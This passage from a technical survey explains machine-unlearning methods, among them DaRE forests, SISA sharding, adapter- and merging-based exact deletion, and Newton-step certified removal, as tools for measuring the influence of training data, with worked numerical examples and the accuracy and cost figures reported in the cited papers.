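where c is 1 for an example with the correct label and 0 for any other. Suppose k is 5, three of the five nearest examples have the correct label and the sixth does not. Removing any of those three lowers the share of correct votes from 0.6 to 0.4, and removing either of the other two leaves it at 0.6. For a group, the analyst skips all the removed examples and takes the next ones in the list.

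Hammoudeh and Lowd credit the n log n result to Jia and colleagues in 2021, who used it to approximate influence in other models. In their method, a pretrained neural network turns each example into a list of features, which a nearest-neighbour classifier then uses. Hammoudeh and Lowd report that the resulting rankings were generally similar to those from leave-one-out retraining of the original model.

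The method is fast, but it is exact only for the nearest-neighbour classifier. With k = 5 and 50,000 training images, at least 49,995 have no influence on the prediction for a given test image, which is unlikely to be true of a neural network. If the pretrained network learned from the forget set, its features also still reflect those examples, as in Feldman and Zhang's last-layer shortcut.

A support vector machine also depends on only some of its training examples. It separates two classes with a boundary that leaves the widest possible margin, and removing a correctly classified example outside the margin doesn't move the boundary. Removing any other example requires updating the model. *Machine Unlearning for Random Forests* (Brophy and Lowd, 2020) lists several exact procedures for this, the earliest from 2001. They were originally designed to speed up leave-one-out cross-validation,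 which tests a model on each example after training it on all the others. Researchers were therefore using exact deletion in place of repeated retraining well before privacy law created a demand for it.

### Naive Bayes and k-means

Naive Bayes is a classifier built from counts. A spam filter might be trained on 100 spam messages, 20 of which contain the word "prize", giving an estimated probability of 0.20 for that word in spam. Deleting one of those 20 messages means subtracting 1 from both counts, which gives 19/99, or about 0.19. The counts for the other words in the message are also reduced by 1. The work depends on the length of the message, not the size of the training set, and a group of messages can be deleted by subtracting the counts for each one.

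Brophy and Lowd credit Cao and Yang (2015) with exact deletion for several models of this type, including some recommendation systems. Training these models uses the data only through sums over the examples, and the choice of sums is fixed in advance.

Deletion is much harder when a model is computed from sums that each depend on the step before, as in k-means. This algorithm divides data into k clusters by repeatedly assigning each point to the nearest of k centres and moving each centre to the average of its points. Removing a point shifts a centre slightly, which may push a second point into another cluster, and from then on all the stored sums may be wrong.

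Ginart and colleagues (2019) introduced a version of k-means that allows exact deletion. Brophy and Lowd describe it as a quantised variant, meaning that it rounds the cluster centres to a grid. Suppose a cluster of 1,000 points on a line has an average of 5.02, and the algorithm rounds centres to the nearest 0.5. Removing a point at 9 lowers the average to 5.016. Both averages round to 5.0, so every later step would have been the same and the stored result is still correct. If a rounded centre changes, the algorithm has to run again.

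Rounding makes deletion fast and keeps it exact for the rounded algorithm, but it changes the influence the analyst wants to measure. The point at 9 would have moved the centre by 0.004 in ordinary k-means, but its influence is exactly zero in the rounded version. Most small influences disappear like this, while a few points near a rounding boundary have a much larger effect than they would have had without rounding.

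### Decision forests

A decision tree puts an input through a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether a patient is over 70, until the input reaches a leaf with a prediction. Each test sits at a node of the tree and consists of an attribute (age) and a threshold (70). The training algorithm starts at the top, picks the test that best separates the labels, splits the examples by its result and repeats this on each side. A random forest averages the predictions of many such trees, each trained with some random choices.

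A tree has no gradients or Hessian, and a single removal can alter it abruptly. If the best test at the top changes, everything below it has to change too. But each choice of test depends only on counts. The usual score for a test is the Gini index, which for two classes is

G = Σ (n_s/n) · 2q_s(1 − q_s)

The sum runs over the two sides s of the split, n is the number of examples at the node, n_s is the number on side s, and q_s is the share of those with a positive label. Lower values are better, and zero means the split separates the labels perfectly.

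Suppose eleven surgical patients reach a node, five of whom had complications. Splitting them by age puts all five on one side with one other patient, for a score of 0.152. Splitting them by length of operation puts four of the five on one side and everyone else on the other, for a score of 0.156. Training picks age because its score is lower. If the company removes the patient who had complications after a short operation, the score for age rises to 0.160 and the score for length falls to zero, so the test at this node must change. If it instead removes one of the other four patients with complications, the scores become 0.160 for age and 0.171 for length, and the test stays the same.

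Brophy and Lowd give a deletion procedure for a variant of the random forest, the DaRE (data removal-enabled) forest. Each node stores its number of examples, the number with a positive label, and the same two counts for one side of every candidate test. Each leaf stores a list of its training examples. To delete an example, the procedure follows its path down the tree, subtracting it from the counts at each node and recomputing the candidate tests' scores. If the best test is unchanged, the procedure moves on to the next node. If another test is now better, the procedure retrains the subtree from that node on the remaining examples in the leaves below, then stops.

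Two changes to ordinary training make retraining rare. First, each node considers only k randomly chosen thresholds per attribute, with k usually between 5 and 25. This leaves fewer counts to store and fewer alternatives that could replace the current best test. Second, nodes in the top few layers can use tests chosen at random, without regard to the labels. Such a node needs rebuilding only when one side of its split has no examples left. Random tests save the most work near the top, where retraining takes the most computation because the nodes hold the most examples. DaRE also omits bootstrapping, the usual step of training each tree on a random resample of the data, because resampling could put several copies of one example in the same tree.

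If no tree's structure changes, deleting an example takes order Tp̃kd operations, where T is the number of trees, p̃ the number of attributes considered per node and d the maximum depth. Training takes order Tp̃nd, so deletion takes on the order of k/n times as many operations as training. Retraining any subtree adds to the operations needed for deletion.

To prove that deletion is exact, Brophy and Lowd have to show that the random thresholds have the same distribution after a deletion as after retraining. A threshold is valid if it lies between two neighbouring values with opposite labels, and a deletion can make it invalid. Suppose two of a node's four valid thresholds were drawn at random, so that each of the six possible pairs had a probability of 1/6. A deletion then invalidates one of the four. If it was in the drawn pair, the procedure replaces it with one of the two unused thresholds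 at random. Each of the three remaining pairs then has a probability of 1/3, the same as after retraining.

The proof appears to omit the case where a deletion also creates a valid threshold. If patients aged 60 and 61 had no complications and one aged 62 did, removing the patient aged 61 creates a new threshold between 60 and 62. Retraining would be as likely to draw this threshold as any other, but the deletion procedure considers it only when it has a threshold to replace. The effect on predictions is probably small because neighbouring thresholds split the data in nearly the same way. Still, the proof does not quite establish that ε is exactly zero.

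### How much faster DaRE is than retraining

Brophy and Lowd tested DaRE on 13 real datasets and one synthetic one, ranging from 14,635 surgical records to 11 million simulated particle collisions. They counted how many examples DaRE could delete in the time it took to retrain once. They either deleted examples at random or drew 1,000 random candidates before each deletion and removed the one that forced the most retraining. For the forests with random tests, they added random layers until cross-validation accuracy fell by a set tolerance. The table gives the geometric mean of the speed-ups over all datasets, with the range in brackets.

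| | Random deletions | Worst of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| No random tests | 257 (6 to 12,232) | 52 (5 to 626) |
| Random tests, tolerance 0.1% | 366 (10 to 9,735) | 79 (8 to 1,106) |
| Random tests, tolerance 1% | 1,272 (145 to 35,856) | 263 (47 to 1,476) |

On the particle-collision data, retraining took 1.3 hours. In that time, a forest with three random layers deleted more than 17,000 examples, at 0.283 seconds each. Its test error was 0.5% higher than without random layers. Without random tests, DaRE scored within 0.2% of a standard random forest on nine of the 14 datasets and clearly better on four. Making every test random would make deletion even easier, but it lowered accuracy on the particle data from 74.4% to 60.8%.

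An analyst who wants the leave-one-out influence of every training example deletes each one once, so the average speed-up for random deletions applies. But removing the most influential examples tends to change a test high up in many trees, and these examples take longest to delete. An analyst who only wants to check a short list of examples suspected of having high influence should therefore expect speed-ups closer to those in the right-hand column of the table. In the worst case, the top test changes in every tree and deletion is no faster than retraining.

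The timings also come from sequences of deletions, each starting from the forest left by the previous one. Leave-one-out influence requires every deletion to start from the original forest, so the program would have to undo each change or work on a copy, which adds time. Copying is slow because DaRE forests are large. On the particle data, the forest takes up 44 gigabytes, compared with 1.3 gigabytes for a standard forest. Including the training data, which retraining also needs, DaRE uses 6 to 26 times as much memory as a standard forest.

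Brophy and Lowd suggest using DaRE to estimate leave-one-out influence but don't test it for that purpose. Comparing a forest before and after a deletion should give a less noisy estimate than comparing two forests trained separately, because tests that remain after the deletion keep their original random choices. Noise enters only where a subtree has to be retrained with new random choices.

Similar accuracy doesn't guarantee that individual training examples have similar influence, however. One example can change the test at the top of a tree in an ordinary forest, but almost never in a DaRE forest with random upper layers, so DaRE probably misses some of the largest effects.

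### Faster deletion in forests

*DynFrs* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) reports deletions 22 to 523 times faster than DaRE's. Much of the gain comes from using each example in only a fraction q of the T trees. Each tree then trains on about qn of the n examples, and a deletion affects only qT trees. Retraining all of those would take about q² times the work of retraining a forest in which every tree uses every example, or a hundredth of the work at q = 0.1. Accuracy held up well at q = 0.1 and 0.2 but fell sharply below 0.1.

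DynFrs also delays retraining. When the best split at a node changes, the program discards the subtree and leaves a tag. It rebuilds only the path that a later input follows, one node at a time. Wang and colleagues switched this feature off for a fair comparison with DaRE on single deletions. Delayed retraining should suit influence analysis, because measuring the effect on one test example requires only one path through each tree.

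But spreading the examples over different trees changes their influence, much as subsampling does for identical documents. At q = 0.1, about 90% of the trees trained on one of two identical records aren't trained on the other, so removing one can have a much larger effect than in a DaRE forest, where every tree is trained on both.

Brophy and Lowd describe a way to delete several examples from DaRE at once, although Wang and colleagues write that DaRE cannot do this. The procedure follows all the removed examples down the tree together and retrains each node at most once. Both methods can therefore estimate the influence of a group of examples. HedgeCut, another method for forests, avoids storing the training data by preparing alternative subtrees in advance for tests that a deletion might change, but according to Wang and colleagues it can remove at most 0.1% of the training set.

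### Boosted trees

Gradient-boosted trees, which are widely used for tabular data, are harder to update because each new tree corrects the errors of the trees before it. Removing an example changes the first tree's predictions for other examples, which changes the errors the second tree corrects, and so on to the last tree.

*Finding Influential Training Samples for Gradient Boosted Decision Trees* (Sharchilev, Ustinovsky and colleagues, 2018) introduces LeafRefit, a method that simplifies the problem by assuming that removing an example leaves every test in every tree unchanged. LeafRefit goes through the trees in order. In each tree, it takes the example out of its leaf, recomputes the value of every leaf and passes the changed predictions on to the next tree. The result equals the retrained model if the assumption holds.

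LeafRefit was evaluated on census records used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. For 2,000 training examples whose removal left the trees' tests unchanged, its ranking by influence agreed perfectly with the ranking from retraining, a score of 1.00. For 2,000 examples whose removal changed at least one test, the score was 0.10. DaRE checks whether the best test has changed and retrains where it has. LeafRefit doesn't check, so an analyst can't tell from its output which kind of example it has removed.

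The assumption also fails often. Brophy, Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Adapting and Evaluating Influence-Estimation Methods for Gradient-Boosted Decision Trees*, compared influence methods on 22 datasets and four common implementations of boosting, and found that removing one or a few examples often makes small but significant changes to the trees. LeafRefit was also slow. Even a slightly faster method from the same paper by Sharchilev and colleagues was slower than retraining from scratch, although they had reported that their methods were much faster.

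Later work on deletion has not solved the problem. OnlineBoosting, a 2023 method, updates boosted trees after a deletion, but Wang and colleagues describe it as approximate. It handled large batches well, but was less than ten times faster than retraining when deleting single examples.

Brophy and colleagues found that leave-one-out retraining reliably identifies the single most influential example for a prediction, as it must by definition, but does poorly at finding the most influential set. Methods that hold the tests fixed did better. One likely reason is that removing one example can change which of two closely matched tests is chosen, and the effect of that change is a poor predictor of what happens when fifty other examples are removed as well. Exact deletion, however fast, would give the same leave-one-out values and so have the same weakness. An analyst has to delete a whole group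 to measure its influence, and leave-one-out scores are a poor guide to which group to try.

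## Splitting the training set so that only a part is retrained

Exact deletion from boosted trees and neural networks is difficult because every training step depends on the steps before it. One alternative is to retrain, but limit how much of the model each example can affect. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) introduced such a method, called SISA ("sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated") training. It works for any class of model, but it replaces the single model with an ensemble, a group of models that vote.

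### How SISA trains and deletes

Suppose a company has 50,000 training examples. SISA splits them at random into S equal parts, called shards, with each example in only one. With S = 20, each shard has 2,500 examples. The company trains a separate model on each shard, and the models never exchange gradients or parameters. To make a prediction, it runs all 20 models on the input and either takes the majority prediction or averages their predicted probabilities.

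SISA also splits each shard into R slices. Training starts on slice 1, then continues on slices 1 and 2 together, then on slices 1 to 3, and so on. After each stage, the company saves a copy of the parameters, called a checkpoint. With R = 50, there are 50 checkpoints per shard and 1,000 in total.

To delete an example in slice 31 of shard 7, the company goes back to that shard's checkpoint from stage 30, when the model had not yet seen the example. It erases the example and repeats the training from stage 31 onward. The other 19 models stay as they were.

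Retraining only the affected part is exact unlearning, for deep networks as well as simple models, because the parameters that are kept never depended on the deleted example. The random split must also look like a fresh split of the remaining data, which it does if the company assigned each example to its shard and slice independently of the others. The voting rule must not depend on the training data, or it would need retraining too. Slicing works only for models that can continue training when new data arrives. Decision trees can't, but they can still use shards, as *An Introduction to Machine Unlearning* (2022) points out.

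According to *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021), SISA is exact when the choice of what to delete doesn't depend on the trained models. The company breaks this condition if it suspects its twelve documents because this ensemble gave the wrong dose. An unlucky split may have contributed to the error, and the same split is still in place after the deletion. Testing a fixed list, such as every example in turn, avoids the problem. The company could also choose the documents using one ensemble and measure their influence in another with a new random split.

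### What a deletion costs

Bourtoule and colleagues measure cost by the number of examples that retraining has to go through, which they found to be proportional to training time. Deleting one of n examples means retraining on n/S − 1 examples, here 2,499, or about a twentieth of a full training run. Slicing multiplies this on average by

2/3 + 1/(3R)

so it never saves more than a third on average, however many slices there are. The stages it skips are the early ones, which use the least data. With 20 shards and 50 slices, one deletion takes about 3.4% of a full run.

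For K random examples deleted together, the expected number of examples to go through is

n(1 − (1 − 1/S)^K) − K

where (1 − 1/S)^K is the probability that a given shard contains none of the K examples. The table shows the result for 20 shards, without slicing.

| Examples deleted together | Average number of shards affected | Share of the data to go through again |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5% |
| 12 | 9.2 | 46% |
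| 60 | 19.1 | 95% |
| 100 | 19.9 | 99% |

With 20 shards, splitting the training set no longer saves computation at 100 deletions. Bourtoule and colleagues put the limit at about three deletions per shard, or 60 in total. Slicing helps little when a large group is deleted, because each shard has to be retrained from the earliest slice that contains a deleted example.

Retraining without the company's twelve documents would take nearly half a training run if they were scattered at random, but only a twentieth if they were all in one shard. Bourtoule and colleagues suggest grouping examples that are likely to need deletion. In their test on photographs of house numbers, this reduced retraining but lowered accuracy from 95.7% to 94.4%. The company would also have to suspect the documents before training in order to group them.

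If each deletion takes a twentieth of a training run, computing leave-one-out influence for all 50,000 examples takes 2,500 full runs, or about 1,700 with 50 slices. Sharding only divides the number of runs by a constant. For the 1.28 million images of ImageNet, 20 shards would still leave about 64,000 runs, compared with the 2,000 that Feldman and Zhang used for subsampling. More shards would reduce the number, but each model would then train on less data.

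### Speed and accuracy in the original tests

Bourtoule and colleagues tested SISA with 20 shards and 50 slices, deleting about 0.003% of each dataset in one batch. The table compares their speed-ups over full retraining with what the formula above predicts for sharding alone.

| | Purchase records | House numbers | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples deleted | 8 | 18 | 39 |
| Predicted speed-up, shards alone | 3.0 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
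| Reported speed-up, shards and slices | 4.63 | 2.45 | 1.36 |
| Loss of accuracy, percentage points | under 2 | under 2 | 19.45 |

The low speed-up on ImageNet is mostly due to the larger number of deletions, which affect about 17 of the 20 shards. For a single deletion, the formulas predict a speed-up of about 30 on all three datasets.

The loss of accuracy, by contrast, depends on the task. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so each model trains on only about 64 photographs per class. The loss in the table is in top-five accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the right label is among the model's five highest-ranked labels. Averaging the models' probabilities instead of counting votes reduced the average loss on ImageNet from 16.14 points to 11.77. Starting from a pretrained network helped more. When Bourtoule and colleagues trained a network on ImageNet and then fine-tuned it on ten shards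 of CIFAR-100, the top-five loss was under 1 point. But SISA can't delete anything the network learned in pretraining.

### Influence on a vote

SISA measures influence on the ensemble's answer. This is the right quantity if the company uses the ensemble in its product. If the company instead uses one model trained on all the data, the influence on that model's answer can be very different.

If the 20 models' probabilities are averaged, a single example affects only one of them, so its influence can't exceed 0.05, a third of Feldman and Zhang's threshold for a significant influence. In a majority vote, one example can change the result only if the other 19 models are almost evenly divided. An example may have more influence than usual on its own shard's model, because it is one of 2,500 training examples instead of one of 50,000. The company could study that model separately, but it would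 then be measuring influence on a model trained on 5% of the data.

A similar problem arises with groups of documents. Suppose the twelve documents end up in nine of the 20 shards. If one document is enough to teach a model the wrong dose, nine models give the wrong dose and the other eleven outvote them. The documents then have no influence on the majority answer, although they might have had a large influence on a single model trained on all the data. If a model needs to see three of the documents to learn the wrong dose, few or none of the models will learn it. If all twelve documents are in one shard, they affect only one vote.

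### Adapters for language models

SISA is hard to use with large language models. *Fast Exact Unlearning for In-Context Learning Data for LLMs* (2024) calculates that splitting fine-tuning data into n shards reduces the compute for a deletion to the order of 1/n of a training run, but multiplies the compute for each answer by n. *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), a survey, describes such methods as rarely practical for modern language models because they need special training pipelines and much more storage. For a model with seven billion parameters at two bytes each, 1,000 checkpoints would take up 14 terabytes.

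Newer methods reduce storage by training only adapters, small additions to a model whose original weights stay fixed. A common type, LoRA, adds the product of two narrow matrices to a large weight matrix. A rank-16 adapter for a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix has about 131,000 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix.

In *Towards Scalable Exact Machine Unlearning Using Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, Basu Roy Chowdhury, Choromanski and colleagues (2024) present S3T, a method that trains different adapters on different slices. S3T first trains the adapter in the network's last layer on slice 1 and freezes it. It then trains the adapter in the layer before on slices 1 and 2, and continues backward through the layers, adding a slice each time. If a deleted example was in slice 3, the company switches off every adapter whose training data included slice 3, which takes no retraining.

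The language-model tests used two Llama 2 models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and a Llama 3 model with 8 billion. Before any deletion, S3T scored about as well as ordinary fine-tuning. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the 13-billion model, for example, scored 51.6% with S3T and 51.8% with ordinary fine-tuning. The timings come from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, where S3T handled 1,000 deletions 2.8 times as fast as SISA and 25 times as fast as full retraining.

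S3T needs to store only one set of adapters per shard, while SISA needs a checkpoint for every slice. But S3T can also train extra sets on the same slices in different orders, so that more adapters remain usable after a deletion. If it uses as many orders as there are slices, it stores as many sets of adapters as SISA stores checkpoints.

Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues call S3T exact because no active part of the model has seen the deleted example. But switching off adapters also discards what the model learned from the rest of slice 3 and all later slices, so the result isn't the model that retraining would produce. An analyst who compared the model before and after the deletion would attribute the effect of losing many examples to just one. To estimate that example's influence, the company would have to retrain the discarded adapters on the remaining data. S3T is better suited to measuring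 the influence of a whole slice that came last in one of the orders.

A simpler design trains one adapter per shard and merges the adapters, so answering a question takes no longer than with a single model. *DP2Unlearning* (2025) describes a method of this kind by Hu and colleagues for language models that make recommendations, and criticises its memory use and poor scaling to large datasets. Kuo, Setlur and colleagues (2025) point out in *Exact Unlearning of Finetuning Data via Model Merging at Scale* that because the method forms its shards by content, deleting an example could change the shards and force the company to repeat all the training.

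### Merged models

Kuo and colleagues instead fine-tune a copy of the base model separately for each user or other source of data, and then average the changes. If θ₀ stands for the base model's parameters and τ_c for the change from fine-tuning on the data of user c, the merged model for T users is

θ₀ + (1/T) Σ τ_c

The merged model depends on the data only through a total, so deleting user u means subtracting τᵤ from that total and dividing by T − 1. The company doesn't need to store each τ_c, because it can repeat the fine-tuning for user u with the same random seed, software and hardware as before and subtract the result.

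However, averaging many models reduces accuracy. Kuo and colleagues' method, SIFT-Masks, first chooses a random direction, up or down, for every weight, and fine-tuning may move the weight only in that direction. For each user, a mask then records which weights changed, using one bit per weight. When the model answers a question for a user, it applies the merged changes only to the weights in that user's mask. Each mask depends only on its own user's data, so deleting another user leaves it valid.

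Most of the tests used models with 0.7 to 1.5 billion parameters. The largest test used comments by 2,500 Reddit users to fine-tune adapters for a 0.7-billion-parameter model. The task was to identify the forum each comment came from.

| | Accuracy | Storage |
|---|---|---|
| Separate adapter for each user | 86% | 95 GB |
| Merged, with masks | 82% | 3.01 GB |
| One adapter trained on all users | 74% | 38 MB |
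| Merged, without masks | 59% | 38 MB |

The reported saving of up to 250 times comes from a smaller test in which all 500 users were deleted one after another, and it is measured by the number of users whose data has to go through training again. For a single deletion, SIFT-Masks takes 20 training steps, while retraining one model on everyone else's data takes up to 800, so the saving is up to 40 times. The initial training takes longer, at 10,000 steps for 500 users.

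Keeping all the separate adapters would make sense for influence analysis, because the company could then remove any user or group of users by subtraction, with no further training. With 2,500 users, the adapters would take up 95 gigabytes of storage and replace the 2,500 retrainings needed to estimate leave-one-out influence. The company could use the same files to estimate the influence of groups. Deleting a single comment would still require retraining the adapter of the user who wrote it.

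Influence in a merged model may even have the opposite sign from influence in a model trained on everyone's data together, because one user's data could help other users in the jointly trained model but harm them in the merged one. When Kuo and colleagues deleted users, accuracy for the remaining users rose, which they attribute to less interference between the merged models. On questions from the programming site Stack Overflow, where different users' data is similar, training one model on all of it gave better results than SIFT-Masks.

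### Separately trained experts

A mixture of experts can also keep sources apart. It is a network with several alternative blocks, called experts, and a router that decides which of them process each piece of text. The experts usually train together, but *FlexOlmo* (2025) trains each one independently on its own dataset and adds the router without joint training. Whenever the company runs the model, it can then leave out an expert, along with the data that expert learned from.

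*FlexOlmo* used public data and seven specialised datasets. Combining the public expert with the others improved performance by a relative 41% on average, and the combined model was 10.1% better on average than models merged by earlier methods. It also outperformed an ordinary mixture of experts trained on all the data with the same amount of computation, so separate training doesn't always reduce performance. Every dataset needs its own block of parameters, so storage grows with each added expert.

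Seven removable experts can be combined in 128 ways, and the company could test all of them without further training to calculate an exact Shapley value for each dataset. If the twelve documents are part of a medical dataset, switching off its expert shows only the influence of the whole dataset, so isolating the documents' influence requires retraining that expert without them. If the public data contains copies of the documents, the model may still give the wrong dose after the expert is switched off or retrained.

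## Removing examples from convex models with one Newton step

Least squares has an exact deletion formula because the curvature of its training loss is the same at every setting of the weights. Logistic regression, the standard linear model for yes-or-no outcomes, predicts a "yes" with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θᵀx)), and the curvature of its loss changes with the weights. The loss is still convex, meaning bowl-shaped, with no separate dips where training could get stuck. Removing a few examples from a large training set moves the minimum only slightly, and a single Newton step, computed from the gradient and the Hessian, usually covers most of that distance.

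### Two estimates that differ in one matrix

Let gᵢ be the gradient of example i's loss at the trained parameters θ, and let S be the forget set. H is the Hessian of the full training loss and H₋S the Hessian of the retained set's loss. The two standard estimates of the retrained parameters are

influence function: θ + H⁻¹ Σ gᵢ

Newton step: θ + H₋S⁻¹ Σ gᵢ

where both sums run over the forget set. The only difference is which Hessian the analyst inverts.

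At θ, the gradients of all the training examples add up to zero, so those of the retained set add up to −Σ gᵢ. The Newton step uses this gradient and the Hessian H₋S to approximate the retained set's loss with a quadratic, then moves to the quadratic's minimum. The influence function starts with every example at weight 1, computes how fast the optimum moves as the forget set's weights begin to fall, and extrapolates at that rate until those weights reach zero. It uses the full Hessian because the forget set is still in the loss at the start.

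Papers do not use the names consistently. Guo and colleagues call their update an influence function, although it inverts the retained set's Hessian. Guo and Cao (2026), in *A Robust Certified Machine Unlearning Method Under Distribution Shift*, write the same update with the full Hessian.

Suppose two of ten surgical patients had complications, and a logistic regression has a single parameter, the log-odds of a complication, ln(p/(1 − p)). Training gives p = 0.2 and log-odds of −1.386. Removing one of the two patients with complications and retraining gives p = 1/9 and log-odds of −2.079, a change of −0.693. The gradient of the removed patient's loss at the original parameter is p − 1 = −0.8. The influence function divides this by the Hessian for all ten patients, 10 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 1.6, and estimates a change of −0.500. The Newton step divides it by the Hessian for the nine retained patients,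 1.44, and estimates −0.556. With 100 patients and 20 complications, the true change is −0.0513, the influence function estimates −0.0500, and the Newton step estimates −0.0505. Both estimates improve quickly as the training set grows.

### How Guo and colleagues turn the step into a certificate

Guo and colleagues' method applies to linear models trained with a convex loss and a penalty of (λn/2)‖θ‖² on the weights θ. During training, it adds a random linear term bᵀθ to the loss, with the entries of b drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. It deletes an example by taking one Newton step.

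The step usually stops a little short of the retrained parameters. At the exact minimum, the gradient of the retained set's loss would be zero, so any gradient that remains is a sign of error, and its direction could give away something about the deleted example. Guo and colleagues prove that the length of the remaining gradient is at most

4γC² / (λ²(n − 1))

where C limits the length of one example's gradient and γ limits how fast the curvature of the loss changes. For logistic regression with inputs of length at most 1, they use C = 1 and γ = 1/4.

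The random term hides this error. If the remaining gradient is u, the parameters after deletion are the exact minimum of a slightly different loss, one with the random term b − u in place of b. Someone who sees only the parameters can't tell whether they came from deletion with the draw b or from retraining with the draw b − u, provided that both draws are about equally likely. With a limit of ε′ on the length of u, this gives an (ε, δ) certificate if

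σ = cε′/ε, where c = √(2 ln(1.5/δ))

Each further removal leaves its own gradient, so after T removals the limit is Tε′. The choice of σ therefore sets a total error budget of σε/c. The algorithm adds up the limits as deletions come in and retrains from scratch when the total exceeds the budget. This accumulation matters to a company that deletes one customer's data after another, but not for leave-one-out influence, because each of those deletions starts from a fresh copy of the original model.

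The method can also delete m examples in one step, but the limit then grows with m² instead of m, because the step uses a single Hessian, computed at the old parameters, for the whole group.

### The first experiments

Guo and colleagues tested the method on four tasks. The MNIST task was to distinguish threes from eights. For LSUN (photographs of scenes) and SST (film reviews), they trained only a linear classifier on features from a public pretrained network. For SVHN (photographs of house numbers), they trained the feature network themselves with differential privacy.

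| | Training time | Time per removal | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 3 or 8 | 15.6 s | 0.04 s | 390 |
| LSUN, 1 million images | 124 s | 0.48 s | 260 |
| SST | 61.5 s | 0.07 s | 880 |
| SVHN | more than 1.5 h | 0.27 s | more than 20,000 |

On LSUN, with ε = 1 and δ = 0.0001, the classifier could handle more than 10,000 removals before it needed retraining. The penalty and the random term lowered its accuracy from 88.6% to 83.3%. A stronger penalty or a larger random term allows more removals but lowers accuracy further.

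The ratio for SVHN is less useful than it looks because retraining there means training the whole network again, whereas deletion changes only the last layer. Like Feldman and Zhang's last-layer shortcut, deletion therefore doesn't capture the forget set's effect on the lower layers. On LSUN and SST, the ratio is a fair comparison as long as the public network was not trained on the forget set.

The error limits were very loose. On MNIST, the formula above gave values several orders of magnitude higher than a second limit, which is computed from the actual data and step. Even the second limit was far above the true remaining gradient. Guo and colleagues didn't compare influence estimates with retraining, but gradients this small are good indirect evidence that the steps ended close to the retrained parameters.

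They also sorted the MNIST images by the size of the Newton step. The images with the largest steps were oddly shaped digits, and those with the smallest were typical threes and eights. Since the error limit grows with the size of the step, the guarantee is weakest for the examples with the most influence.

### The cost of n leave-one-out estimates

For a linear model with d weights and n training examples, forming the Hessian takes on the order of nd² operations, and inverting it takes on the order of d³. An analyst can form the full Hessian in advance and subtract the forget set's contribution for each removal. Each removal then takes on the order of d³ operations, regardless of n.

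For a single example, even the new inversion is unnecessary. In a linear model, example i contributes aᵢxᵢxᵢᵀ to the Hessian, where aᵢ is the curvature of its loss, pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) in logistic regression. This is the same kind of matrix as in least squares, so the Sherman–Morrison formula applies again. If the penalty stays fixed, the Newton step becomes

θ₋ᵢ ≈ θ + H⁻¹gᵢ / (1 − hᵢ), where hᵢ = aᵢxᵢᵀH⁻¹xᵢ

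This is the influence function divided by 1 − hᵢ, where hᵢ is the analogue of leverage. In the example with ten patients, hᵢ is 0.1, so the result is −0.500/0.9 = −0.556. Guo and colleagues' penalty shrinks slightly with each removal, but by the same amount whichever example is removed, so one inverse works for all of them.

Each estimate now takes order d² operations, and all n take order nd², about as many as forming the Hessian once. With 60,000 examples and 784 weights, that is about 37 billion multiplications, compared with 29 trillion for inverting a separate Hessian for every example. Removing a group of twelve examples with the same algebra requires solving a system of twelve equations, as in least squares.

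### Reading a small effect through large noise

Suppose a logistic regression is trained on 60,000 images of 784 pixels each, with inputs scaled to length at most 1, λ = 0.01, ε = 1 and δ = 0.0001. The limit on the remaining gradient is 1/(0.01² × 59,999), or about 0.167. The constant c is about 4.39, so σ is about 0.73, and the random vector b, which has 784 entries, typically has length 0.73 × √784, or about 20.5.

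The penalty makes the loss curve upward by at least λn = 600 in every direction, so a gradient of length 20.5 can shift the minimum by at most 20.5/600, or about 0.034. A single example's gradient, including its share of the penalty, has length at most 2, so removing the example shifts the minimum by at most 2/600, or 0.0033. The Newton step's error is at most 0.167/600, or 0.00028. Because the inputs have length at most 1, a shift in the parameters changes a predicted probability by at most a quarter of the shift's length.

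| | Largest shift in the parameters | Largest change in a predicted probability |
|---|---|---|
| Random term | 0.034 | 0.0085 |
| Removing one example | 0.0033 | 0.0008 |
| Error of the Newton step | 0.00028 | 0.00007 |

The random term can move the parameters ten times as far as any single example can. Influence can still be measured because the models before and after deletion share the same draw of b, so the shift of 0.034 almost entirely cancels when the company subtracts one model's prediction from the other's.

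The random term doesn't cancel completely, because it moves the point at which the company measures the effect of removing data. In logistic regression, a shift of 0.034 changes each example's curvature and gradient by at most about 3.5%, so the influence should change by only a few per cent. If the company doesn't need the certificate, it can avoid this change by setting b to zero, and the limit on the Newton step's error still holds.

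That limit is also much tighter than the one the certificate gives. At ε = 1, the certificate alone allows an error of 0.46 in an average probability, while the calculation behind it limits the error for a single model to 0.00007.

Most examples shift the parameters by much less than 0.0033, but the limit on the error is also lower for smaller shifts. Guo and colleagues' proof implies that the error is at most γ/λ (here 25) times the square of the step's length. The error is therefore at most 8% of a step of 0.0033, and less than 1% of a step of 0.0003.

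The error limit is looser for larger groups. Removing twelve examples at once can shift the parameters by up to 0.04, and the error limit, 25 × 0.04², is also 0.04. Removing them one at a time, with a new Hessian after each, keeps the total error below 0.0034. A weaker penalty loosens the limit even more, because the limit is proportional to 1/λ³. At λ = 0.001, it is 0.28 for a single example, about eight times the largest shift the example could cause.

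In such cases, the company can measure the remaining gradient instead of relying on a formula. This takes one pass over the retained set. For that deletion, the distance to the retrained parameters is at most the gradient's length divided by the smallest curvature that the penalty guarantees, which is λ times the number of retained examples.

### How accurate the two estimates are

Worst-case limits are a poor guide to the usual error. Koh and colleagues found in 2019 that the Newton step could be much more accurate than the influence function for groups of examples. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2026) note this finding in *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions*, and add that existing theory couldn't explain it. Earlier proofs required the loss to curve upward by a minimum amount at every setting of the parameters. In logistic regression, only a penalty can ensure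 this, and the penalties people use are small. With the penalty that usually gives the best predictions, of order d/n, the earlier error limits grow with the training set instead of shrinking.

Rubinstein and Hopkins's proof requires the loss to curve upward enough only near the point where the Newton step ends, a region that an analyst can locate without retraining. The proof first bounds the gradient that remains there. If the loss curves upward enough around that point, moving away in any direction soon raises the loss faster than the remaining gradient can lower it, so the minimum must be close by.

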